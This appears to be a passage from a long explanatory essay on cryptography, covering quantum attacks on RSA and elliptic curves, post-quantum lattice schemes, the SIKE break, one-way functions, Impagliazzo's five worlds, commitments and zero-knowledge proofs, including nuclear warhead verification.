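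Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Dividing successive powers of 5 by 33, the modulus from the earlier RSA example, leaves remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again. The sequence repeats every ten steps, so its period is 10. Since 5^10 leaves 1, the square of 5^5 also leaves 1. 5^5 leaves 23, so 33 must divide 23^2 − 1, which is 22 × 24. The 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and the 24 shares the factor 3. This is the earlier trick with two squares, with 1 as one of the squares. The method fails for some starting numbers, in which case the breaker picks another.

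An ordinary computer cannot list the remainders for a 2,048-bit modulus, because the period is usually hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a combination of all the exponents and calculate the remainder for the whole combination in one run. Measuring the result then would give only one random remainder, so the machine first applies a transformation like the one that separates a chord into its notes. The parts of the combination that do not fit the period cancel out, and those that fit it reinforce each other. A measurement then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the period, though it may take several runs.

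The same idea finds discrete logarithms, which breaks both Diffie-Hellman key exchange and the more compact version that most websites now use, in which the two sides add points on an elliptic curve instead of multiplying remainders. Nobody knows a subexponential attack on well-chosen curves using ordinary computers, so a 256-bit curve gives about 128 bits of security, as much as an RSA modulus of around 3,000 bits. Against a quantum computer, the curve's smaller size is a disadvantage, because attacking smaller numbers takes fewer qubits.

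*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that a quantum computer needs a little over 0.3n^3 Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time, to factor an n-bit modulus. The key owner's work to decrypt also grows as n^3. Breaking the cipher therefore takes roughly a constant multiple of the work of hiding, and more computing power no longer increases the hider's advantage.

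The figures in Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, are even less encouraging for the owner. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies the owner's work by eight but the breaker's by only about six, from 6.5 billion Toffoli gates to 40 billion. The breaker also needs nearly twice as many error-corrected qubits, but both increases are far smaller than a factor of 500 billion.

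### Grover's algorithm

Quantum computers weaken shared-key ciphers much less. In 1996 Lov Grover, also at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer can find the right key among 2^n possible keys in about 2^(n/2) steps. Against this attack, AES-128 has 64 bits of security and AES-256 has 128. Other researchers have proved that no quantum computer can do substantially better if it can only try keys and see whether they work. To beat Grover's algorithm, a breaker would have to find some pattern inside the cipher.

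Even 64 bits of security give more protection than usual here, because the steps have to happen one after another. Google's researchers assume a fast machine that takes about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that speed, 2^64 tests of an AES key would take nearly 9 million years even if each test needed only one gate, and a real test needs many. Using a million machines would make the search only a thousand times faster, rather than a million times faster as in an ordinary search.

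NIST does not ask anyone to replace these ciphers. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's view that approved shared-key methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its five levels of quantum resistance. This does not protect users who agreed their AES key by Diffie-Hellman, since an attacker who has recorded the exchange could recover the key with a large enough quantum computer, without attacking AES.

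### How large a machine Shor's algorithm needs

Perhaps one qubit operation in a thousand produces an error, and factoring a large number takes billions of operations. Designers therefore combine hundreds of physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. Most of the physical qubits in any estimate are there to correct errors.

Gidney and Ekerå calculated in 2019 that 20 million physical qubits could factor RSA-2048 in eight hours. Six years later Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. He assumed the same hardware, so the saving in qubits came entirely from better methods. He used approximate arithmetic, following earlier work by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, so that the machine never has to store a full-length number. He also packed idle qubits about three times as densely and saved qubits in the part of the machine that prepares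 special states for the Toffoli gates. Gidney sees no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten on the same assumptions, but he recalls the cryptographers' saying that "attacks always get better".

Breaking elliptic curves takes a smaller machine. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in about 20 minutes, down from an earlier estimate of 9 million qubits. Half of the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's key, so a machine that had done that half in advance could finish about nine minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might redirect a payment before it went through.

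| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |

The Google team kept its circuits secret and published a proof that it had them. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), someone else published a construction for the main step that needs similar resources in June, about three months later.

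Lower numbers have appeared since, but they assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that naturally suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The number of qubits doubles to about 45,000 under a less favourable assumption. ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* notes that the study has not been peer reviewed and that its lead researchers work for Alice & Bob, which is developing these qubits. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports an estimate of 10,000 for machines built from single atoms. Babbush and colleagues estimate that such machines run perhaps a hundred to a thousand times slower than superconducting ones, so they could attack keys that stay exposed for a long time but probably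 not a payment in progress.

Today's best processors have hundreds of qubits, according to Live Science, so all these estimates describe machines that don't exist yet. But they show how hard it is to allow for future methods. Anyone who felt safe in 2019 because 20 million qubits seemed a distant prospect lost most of that margin in six years, even though the estimates assumed the same hardware.

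### The deadlines for replacing public keys

NIST finished its timetable in October 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the agency will discourage RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch sooner, adopting new key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031. The NSA sets its own dates for national security systems. In slides on the agency's policy, Stern (2025) says that newly bought systems should be able to use quantum-resistant methods from 2027. Stern (2026) says that all equipment should be able to use these methods by 2030 and that all systems should be quantum-resistant by 2031. AES-256 remains on Stern's 2026 list of approved ciphers.

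Although the machines may be many years away, there are two reasons to set these dates early. Earlier changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years, and the secrets themselves have to last. The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested adding the two periods together. If a hospital needs 10 years to change its systems and its records must stay private for another 15, the last record it encrypts in the old way has to resist attack until 25 years from now. If a large enough quantum computer arrives before then, the hospital is already too late to protect some of its records.

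Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins locked by an early type of script that makes the public key visible to anyone. Many of the owners have died or lost their private keys. Nobody can transfer those coins to a stronger scheme, so they will stay where they are until someone has a machine that can take them.

### Learning with errors

The main replacements for RSA and Diffie-Hellman depend on lattice problems being hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a typical lattice problem is to find the grid point closest to a given point. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known methods take exponential time on both ordinary and quantum computers. Nobody has found a period in these problems that Shor's method could use.

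Most of the new schemes use a version called learning with errors. Suppose Alice has two secret numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and works with remainders after division by 17. She makes up three equations and publishes them with each answer slightly wrong.

| Left side | True answer | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 7y | 13 | 14 |
| 9x + 2y | 3 | 2 |
| 5x + 11y | 2 | 3 |

Anyone could find x and y from the true answers by school algebra, but using the published answers in the first two equations gives x = 5 and y = 4, which is wrong. School algebra involves multiplying equations and subtracting one from another, and these steps increase the errors until they are as large as the numbers themselves. A breaker can still solve the toy version by guessing the errors, because there are only 27 combinations if each error is −1, 0 or 1, but with hundreds of equations there are far too many to try.

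Bob can use the published equations to send Alice a single bit. He adds up a random selection, say the first and third, and gets 9x + y = 0, since 14 + 3 is 17, which leaves no remainder when divided by 17. To send a 0, he transmits this equation unchanged. To send a 1, he adds 8, about half of 17, to the right side and transmits 9x + y = 8. Alice knows that 9x + y is really 15. If she receives 0, that is 2 more than 15 (counting round from 15 through 16 to 0), which is close to zero, so she reads a 0. If she receives 8, that is 10 more, which is close to half of 17, so she reads a 1. The errors in the equations are small enough for Alice to read the bit correctly, but they prevent everyone else from solving for x and y.

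If one plots each list of answers as a single point, the lists of exactly correct answers form a regular grid, called a lattice. Alice's published list is a point slightly off the grid, and finding her secret means finding the nearest grid point.

NIST's standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, adds further errors to what Bob sends and uses remainders modulo 3,329. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, explain that ML-KEM is often as fast as elliptic curves but sends 2,272 bytes per exchange, compared with 64. This is evidently practical, since more than 35% of the human web traffic reaching their company, Cloudflare, in 2025 already had post-quantum encryption.

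How long it will last is less certain. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein is the best-known critic of relying on lattices alone. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, he notes that a 2010 paper proposed 256-dimensional lattices and claimed that breaking them would take about 2^150 operations. Many small improvements in attacks have since brought that figure far down. More followed in October and December 2025 and in February 2026, each claimed to remove a few bits of security. ML-KEM uses at most 1,024 dimensions, and Bernstein asks whether that will look as naive in 15 years as 256 does now. He also points to a 2009 encryption system, built on lattices with extra algebraic structure, that a quantum computer could break in polynomial time.

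Bernstein wrote this while campaigning against a proposed internet standard, and none of the recent improvements in attacks brings ML-KEM close to being broken. Longer keys can offset the loss of a few bits of security at a time, at least for new messages. But his advice to keep using an elliptic curve scheme alongside the lattice one seems sensible, because it adds little overhead and an attacker would have to break both.

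### SIKE

The other kind of failure can come suddenly, as it did for SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum encryption. People liked SIKE for its unusually short keys. Its users agreed on a secret by taking hidden walks from one elliptic curve to another. In July 2022 NIST put SIKE forward for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke the smallest version, which was supposed to be about as strong as AES-128. The attack ran on one core of an ordinary processor and took 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

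The attack used no quantum computer. So that the two users could arrive at the same secret, each also had to publish where their walk had taken certain points on the starting curve. Castryck and Decru saw that a theorem from 1997 let them use this extra information to retrace the walk step by step. The largest version, supposedly comparable to AES-256, took about 21 hours to break, so even a much longer key delayed them by less than a day. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea for more than a decade, and on any reasonable reading of the published attacks, SIKE had its full 128 bits of security until the week this attack removed almost all of it.

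### Why shared-key ciphers have held better

DES was broken because its key was too short for the machines of the 1990s, and users could fix that by encrypting three times. AES has now been public for longer than DES had been when it was broken. The best general attack on the full AES-128, published in 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Users need at most a key twice as long to resist quantum search.

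Public-key schemes have done worse. Sieving methods forced RSA keys to grow from a few hundred bits to 2,048 or more, and the same techniques weakened the original Diffie-Hellman. Shor's algorithm would break both, along with elliptic-curve schemes, on a large enough quantum computer. Classical attacks have already broken the knapsack system and SIKE.

The difference comes from what each kind of cipher has to do. A shared-key cipher only has to scramble the message in a way that the key can undo, so if a pattern survives the scrambling, the designer can add another round. A public-key scheme has to publish something tied to the private key by an exact rule, such as the product of two primes or a power of a known number, because otherwise strangers could not use it. The breaker gets that rule too, along with whatever mathematicians have learned or will learn about it. The designer can't add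 rounds to make the rule unrecognisable, because the scheme would stop working.

Two AI agents that received a long shared key from a common owner could protect their messages with AES alone and ignore Shor's algorithm. Agents that meet for the first time over an open network have to trust a problem with algebraic structure, because Barak and Mahmoody's theorem limits pure scrambling to a quadratic gap between the agents' work and an eavesdropper's. Such problems have had a mixed record since 1977.

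## Since 1982: one-way functions, the assumption underneath

Codebreakers have so far broken ciphers one at a time, by finding mathematical shortcuts specific to each, as they did with SIKE and the knapsack system. If someone found a general way to reverse easy computations, every cipher with a key shorter than its messages would fail at once. Cryptographers rule out such a method by assuming that some functions are one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to invert. Whether one-way functions exist is unproven, and Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call the question the most important open problem in cryptography.

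### What makes a function one-way

A function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. Some algorithm computes f(x) in a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of x.
2. Let x be a random string of n bits. For every polynomial-time algorithm A, which may toss coins, and every constant c, the probability that f(A(n, f(x))) = f(x) is below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

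The breaker, algorithm A, is given the length n and the output f(x), and it succeeds if it finds any input that gives this output, not necessarily the original x. If it had to find x itself, a function that sends every input to 0 would count as one-way, since nobody can recover x from a 0.

As n grows, the breaker's chance of success must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n^2 and the reciprocal of every higher power of n. Cryptographers call such a chance negligible. A chance of 1/n^3 would be too high, because a breaker who intercepted about n^3 messages could expect to read one.

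This definition is asymptotic because it applies only "once n is large enough", so it guarantees nothing about a 128-bit key. A function can also meet the definition even if a subexponential attack exists. Multiplying two large primes may therefore be one-way even though the number field sieve can factor the product in subexponential time. It is not one-way if A can be a quantum algorithm, because Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time.

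The breaker faces a random x because hiders choose their keys at random. A problem that is hard only in rare cases would leave almost all hiders unprotected. Satisfiability, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a given list of conditions. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. But 1,000n random conditions, each involving three variables, almost always contradict one another. As Liu and Pass point out, a program that always answers "no" is then almost always right.

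The hard inputs can be a small minority, though. If every efficient breaker fails on at least 1% of inputs, the hider can apply the function to 1,000 random inputs and require the breaker to invert all 1,000 results. A breaker who inverts them separately succeeds with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and a theorem that Andrew Yao published in 1982 implies that working on them together does not help much.

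### Semantic security

A one-way function can reveal part of x even when recovering all of x is hard. In the earlier Diffie-Hellman example, Alice sent 8 and Bob sent 19, both powers of 5 modulo 23. An observer who raises 8 to the 11th power and divides by 23 gets a remainder of 1, which happens only when the secret exponent is even. Doing the same with 19 gives 22, so Bob's exponent is odd. This test is quick even with enormous primes, where finding the whole exponent is slow.

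Such leaks mattered to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two Berkeley students who wanted to let people play poker over the telephone, where revealing even the colour of a card spoils the game. Their 1982 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed a scheme that hides all partial information.

Simple RSA cannot do this, because it always encrypts the same message in the same way. With the toy key from before, Alice encrypted 4 as 31. If the observer knows that she will send either 4 or 5, he can encrypt both with Bob's public key and see which one gives 31.

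Goldwasser and Micali solved this by adding randomness. Suppose Bob publishes the modulus 33 again, together with the number 2, which is not a square modulo either of his secret primes, 3 and 11. To send a 1, Alice squares a random number that shares no factor with 33 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which might be 16 or 25. To send a 0, she doubles the square before taking the remainder, which gives 32 or 17. Bob divides what he receives by 3. A remainder of 1 means Alice sent a 1, and a remainder of 2 means she sent a 0. With a large modulus, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the primes.

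Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, the journal version, state exactly what the scheme promises, a property now known as semantic security. Anything an efficient observer can work out about the message from the ciphertext, he could also have worked out without it. In modern notation, for every efficient observer A who sees the ciphertext E(m) there is an efficient observer B who does not, such that for any property g of the message m,

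|Pr[A(E(m), h(m)) = g(m)] − Pr[B(h(m)) = g(m)]| is negligible.

Here h(m) is whatever both observers already know about the message, including its length.

This is Shannon's perfect secrecy, except that it assumes the breaker has limited computing power and allows a tiny chance of failure. Dodis notes that a short key requires both changes. Some chance of failure is unavoidable because even a breaker with very little time has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing a 128-bit key.

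The promise covers only what an observer can learn from the ciphertext. An observer who has already inferred from the fuel lorries that an attack is coming will still expect it, even though the encrypted order has leaked nothing.

### Stretching a short seed

Goldwasser and Micali assumed that a particular problem about squares is hard. For users who already share a key, any one-way function is enough, because it lets them stretch a short random seed into a long keystream that an efficient observer cannot distinguish from coin tosses. They can then use the keystream like a one-time pad.

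The toy arithmetic modulo 23 also shows how the stretching works. A generator starts with a secret seed s between 1 and 22, such as 20. At each step, it outputs a 1 if s is above 11 and a 0 otherwise, then replaces s with 5^s mod 23.

| Secret number | 20 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The toy version soon repeats itself, but with a prime of several hundred digits the users can keep going for as long as they like. Manuel Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could predict these bits noticeably better than chance could also compute discrete logarithms. The proof would not work if the users output whether each number was odd or even, because the test above reveals that.

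A device that stretches a seed in this way is called a pseudorandom generator. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed how to build one from any one-way function. The general case is much harder because a one-way function can produce some outputs far more often than others. The construction therefore has to mix the function's inputs and outputs to even out the randomness.

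Users of a keystream have to keep track of which parts they have used. Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali removed this need with pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function is like a table of 2^128 random-looking entries that anyone with the key can look up in any order. To find an entry, users stretch the 128-bit key to 256 bits, keep the left half if the first bit of the entry's number is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then repeat this on the half they kept for each remaining bit. To encrypt a message, the sender combines it with a randomly chosen entry and sends the result along with the entry's number, so the same message looks different every time.

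One-way functions also make digital signatures possible. To sign a single yes or no, Alice first picks two random strings and publishes f of each. Later she reveals the first string for "yes" or the second for "no". Anyone can check the string by applying f, but a forger would have to invert f. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a full signature scheme.

Impagliazzo and Luby showed the converse, that each of these tools would itself yield a one-way function. Hiders can therefore safely use a short shared key for long messages if and only if one-way functions exist. The definition of a one-way function guarantees only that the gap between the hider's work and the observer's grows faster than any polynomial, which may be less than the exponential gap that Nash conjectured.

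### Strangers appear to need more

Nobody knows how to get public-key encryption from one-way functions alone, and in 1989 Impagliazzo and Rudich gave a reason. Their argument uses an imagined world with two public machines. One is a perfect scrambler, and the other quickly solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check, as long as the problem does not involve the scrambler. The scrambler is a one-way function, so this world has one-way functions, along with shared-key ciphers and signatures. But strangers cannot agree on a secret there. Impagliazzo and Rudich's eavesdropper has to simulate Alice and Bob repeatedly, which the second machine makes fast, and needs only a polynomial number of queries to the scrambler.

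Most constructions in cryptography treat the one-way function as a sealed box, so they would work equally well in this imaginary world. Public-key encryption would fail there, so no construction of that kind can produce it. Someone might still find a construction that produces it by using the function's inner workings.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Computer scientists write P for the class of problems that are easy to solve and NP for the class whose solutions are easy to check. Cryptography might not be safe even if P and NP differ, though people often assume it would be. Impagliazzo (1995) shows why in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, which describes five possible worlds, any of which might be ours.

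| World | What is true there | Large gap with a short shared key? | Large gap between strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding them is also hard | No | No |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to make, but not together with their solutions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes | No |
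| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes | Yes |

He illustrates them with a professor who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve but the professor can.

In Algorithmica, everything easy to check is easy to solve, so the professor cannot win. Kabanets and Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, explain that inverting a function f means searching for an x that gives the required output, and anyone can check a proposed x by computing f(x). Every function that is easy to compute is therefore also easy to invert. People could identify each other only by physical means, such as a measurement that is hard to fake.

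In Heuristica, P and NP differ, but the professor might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. A hider in the professor's position would work harder than the breaker.

Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the worlds he describes. The professor can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either. Suppose he had a program that turned random bits into a hard problem and its solution. Without one-way functions, Gauss could work back from the problem to the random bits and run the program on them to get the solution. Hard problems are useless to a hider if the intended recipient can't solve them either. An observer in Pessiland could also learn to predict many unknown programs from their behaviour, which would matter to agents trying to hide their plans.

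In Minicrypt the professor can finally beat Gauss, by picking x and asking him to invert f(x). In Cryptomania he can also agree with a favourite pupil on a problem and its answer by talking in front of the whole class.

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Showing that hiders have a large gap would also require ruling out Heuristica and Pessiland. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world but called public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because every system trusted at the time relied on factoring or related problems. Lattices have since provided a separate foundation. But Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, say we still do not know which world we live in.

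In defining his worlds, Impagliazzo deliberately ignores the difference between a fast polynomial algorithm and one that takes n^100 steps. If the best general method for NP problems took n^100 steps, we would live in Algorithmica, but using it to attack a 128-bit key would take 2^700 steps, far more than trying every key, so hiders might be no less safe in practice.

### Levin's function and Liu and Pass's theorem

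Levin narrowed the question to a single function, which he constructed to be one-way if any one-way function exists. Roughly, it treats the first log n bits of its input as a program and the rest as data, runs the program on the data for a limited time, and outputs the program and its result. If some program computes a one-way function, a random input contains that program with probability about 1/n. The breaker therefore fails on roughly that share of inputs, and Yao's method of repetition turns the function into one that is hard to invert on almost all inputs.

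A hider could use this function without knowing which program provides the protection. But the function is useless in practice, because even a 100-bit program would need an input of about 2^100 bits.

Liu and Pass found a more natural problem with the same status. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 1 in 500 have one that is even 10 bits shorter.

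They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The equivalence holds for any polynomial time limit slightly above n, such as 1.01n.

The one-way function built from a hard K^t takes a program and a length ℓ, runs the first ℓ bits of the program, and outputs ℓ and whatever those bits print. Anyone who could invert it could find the shortest program for a string by asking for a program of 1 bit, then 2 bits, and so on until one worked. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

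For the other direction, suppose a generator stretches a 1,000-bit seed to a million bits. The output looks random, but it has a short program, made up of the seed and the generator. A truly random string almost never has one, so an algorithm that computed K^t could tell the two apart and break the generator. But such outputs are extremely rare among all million-bit strings, so an algorithm that is right on most strings could still be wrong on every one of them. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits and preserves nearly all the randomness of the seed, so its outputs are too common for the algorithm to get them all wrong.

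So whether hiders with a short shared key can outpace breakers depends on whether it is hard to recognise hidden order in strings. Soviet mathematicians were already discussing versions of this problem in the 1960s as ones that might require brute-force search. Nobody has solved it since, which is some evidence that one-way functions exist. But the evidence that factoring is hard is of the same kind, and factoring methods kept improving. Even a proof that K^t is hard to compute in the worst case would not settle whether one-way functions exist, because nobody has shown that this implies the required kind of average-case hardness.

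### Smaller gaps without one-way functions

Hiders might keep a modest advantage even if one-way functions do not exist. Fine-grained cryptography studies schemes that take N steps to use and N^c steps to break, for some fixed c above 1. Merkle's scheme, with its quadratic gap, is the original example.

Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, propose a function based on linear equations. The hider picks a random n-by-n matrix M and a secret list x of n numbers, then publishes M and the product Mx. The arithmetic uses remainders, as in the lattice schemes, but adds no errors. Computing the product takes about n^2 steps. Recovering x means solving n equations in n unknowns, which takes about n^2.372 steps by the fastest established methods. This gap could exist even if P = NP, since solving such equations is already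 easy in the usual sense.

But the gap is very small. Breaking takes at most the 1.186th power of the work of hiding, so if both sides get a thousand times more computing power, breaking takes at most about 3.6 times as long. The hider would have to spend more than 10^32 steps on each message to offset a breaker with a million times the hider's budget. The gap may also be shrinking. Couteau and colleagues mention an unpublished claim by OpenAI to have lowered the exponent from 2.372 to 2.25 for complex numbers, and a later preprint that claims the same for every kind of arithmetic the scheme might use. If these claims are right, the factor of 3.6 would fall to 2.4.

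Their main result is that the hider's function can be safe even if hard matrices are rare. Suppose an algorithm can solve a small but reasonable share of random systems. A user with a difficult system can change its matrix slightly, in about n^2 steps and without changing the solution, and repeat this until the algorithm can solve it. This works for all but an exponentially small fraction of matrices. The function is therefore safe as long as slightly more than that tiny fraction of matrices are hard for every fast algorithm. It is still unknown whether one hard matrix of each size would be enough.

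Larger polynomial gaps may require one-way functions. One candidate for such a gap hides k numbers that add up to zero in a long list of random ones, and finding them should get harder as k grows. But according to a result by Alman, Huang and Yeo, if one-way functions do not exist, this problem is easier than conjectured once k is large enough. Kühnemann, Polak and Rosen (2025), who report this result in *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem*, expect the same for their own candidate, which hides a group of matching vectors.

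Strangers would be worse off without one-way functions. Merkle's puzzles need a scrambler that observers can attack only by trying keys, and without one-way functions an observer could solve each puzzle almost at once. LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams built a key exchange from fine-grained problems, but it relies on another of the problems that Alman, Huang and Yeo's result affects. Like Merkle's puzzles, it has only a quadratic gap, and according to Kühnemann and colleagues, nobody knows whether a fine-grained scheme can do better.

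If one-way functions did not exist, hiders who could meet in advance could still use the one-time pad, which does not rely on any hard problem. Strangers could make an eavesdropper's work at most polynomially greater than their own.

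## Since 1985: proving one fact while hiding the rest

The two agents in the earlier example fought over a resource worth 100 because neither knew that the odds were even. Encryption alone would not have helped them. Each could have shown the other everything it knew, but that would also have exposed its plans and weak points. The mathematics behind encryption also lets a hider prove one fact about a secret without revealing the rest. Strong concealment therefore need not lead to misjudgement if the hider wants to be believed.

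### Commitments

A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. Alice sends Bob a string that fixes a value, and later opens it by revealing the value and the randomness she used. The commitment must be hiding, so that Bob learns nothing about the value before she opens it, and binding, so that Alice cannot open it to a different value. Two people can use a commitment to toss a coin by telephone: Alice commits to heads or tails, Bob guesses which, and Alice opens the commitment.

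Moni Naor showed how to make commitments from a pseudorandom generator, which can be built from any one-way function. Bob sends Alice a random string R of 384 bits. Alice picks a random 128-bit seed and uses the generator to stretch it to 384 bits. To commit to 0 she sends the stretched string unchanged, and to commit to 1 she first flips every bit where R has a 1. Either way, Bob sees a string that looks random. Alice opens the commitment by revealing the seed.

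To cheat, Alice would need two seeds whose stretched strings differ in exactly the places where R has a 1. There are only 2^256 pairs of seeds but 2^384 possible strings R, so the chance that such a pair exists is at most 1 in 2^128. Unlimited computing power would not improve Alice's chances, but it would let Bob try every seed and read the commitment early. Other commitments hide the value forever but let Alice change it if she has enough computing power. No commitment made only by exchanging messages can avoid both problems, because with enough computing power Alice can find a way to switch values if several fit the messages, and Bob can find the value if only one fits.

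### The three-colouring protocol

Ordinary proofs tend to give away more than the fact they prove. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston give the example of proving that a number is not prime by revealing its factors. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs, which avoid this. An honest prover convinces the checker, a prover with a false claim almost always fails, and the checker learns only that the claim is true.

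They defined "learns nothing" precisely, in much the same way as semantic security. For every efficient checker there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that produces fake records of the conversation without the prover's help. If no efficient observer can tell the fakes from real records, then the checker can work out nothing after the conversation that he couldn't have worked out without it.

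Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon found a zero-knowledge proof that works for a huge range of claims. It concerns a network of points, some joined by lines. Alice claims that she can colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring can be extremely hard to find in a large network, and she wants to keep hers secret.

1. Alice shuffles the three colours at random, for instance by turning all red points blue, all blue points green and all green points red. She commits to the new colour of each point separately and sends Bob all the commitments.
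2. Bob picks one line at random.
3. Alice opens the commitments for the two points at its ends.
4. Bob checks that the two colours differ. They then start again with a new shuffle and new commitments.

Suppose the network has four points, with a line joining each pair, six lines in all. Three colours are not enough, so Alice's claim is false. The best she can do is give two points the same colour and hope that Bob does not pick the line between them. She goes undetected in one round with probability 5/6, but through 100 rounds only about once in 83 million attempts.

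If a network with m lines has no valid colouring, at least one line is bad in every round, so Alice's chance of surviving k rounds is at most (1 − 1/m)^k, which is less than e^(−k/m). With 1,000 lines, this limit is about 37% after 1,000 rounds and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Each further 1,000 rounds divides it by about 2.7, so Bob can make it as small as he likes with modest extra work.

Bob sees only two different colours in each round, and the shuffle makes all six ordered pairs equally likely. He cannot combine what he sees in different rounds, because red in one round may be blue in the next. The simulator guesses which line Bob will pick, gives its two ends different random colours and fills the other commitments with arbitrary values. If Bob picks another line, the simulator discards the round and tries again. The resulting record looks just like a real one, although the simulator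 has no valid colouring. Bob cannot use his record to convince anyone else, because he could have faked it the same way.

The protocol works for any claim whose proof is easy to check, because a standard procedure turns the claim into a network that has a valid colouring exactly when the claim has a valid proof. The same procedure turns the proof into the colouring. Alice could use the protocol to show that she knows the factors of a number, or that an encrypted file contains a figure above 60. She needs only one-way functions, which she uses to make the commitments, so this kind of proof would be possible even in Minicrypt, where strangers cannot agree on a secret key.

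With Naor's commitments, the hardness gap protects only the hidden colouring. Even a prover immensely more capable than the checker cannot make it accept a false claim, except with the tiny probability above. But the colouring, like any stored ciphertext, can still be attacked later.

### Inspecting a warhead

Similarly, a country that dismantles nuclear warheads under a treaty wants to show inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing their design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

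Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. He sees only the totals, which depend mostly on the random number Alice started with.

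In the warhead scheme, the marbles are bubbles that form in a gel when neutrons strike it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. The inspector and the host country first agree on a reference count, such as 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would show with nothing in front of the neutron beam. If the host expects a detector behind a certain part of the warhead to gain 300 bubbles, it secretly preloads that detector with about 700. After the measurement, every detector should show 1,000 bubbles, give or take random noise, and the inspector has learned nothing about the warhead. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

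The host could try to cheat by preloading detectors to suit a fake. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set of detectors to use on the inspected item and which on a reference warhead, such as one from a deployed missile. If one item is fake, a set prepared for it has a 50% chance of being used on the real one. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

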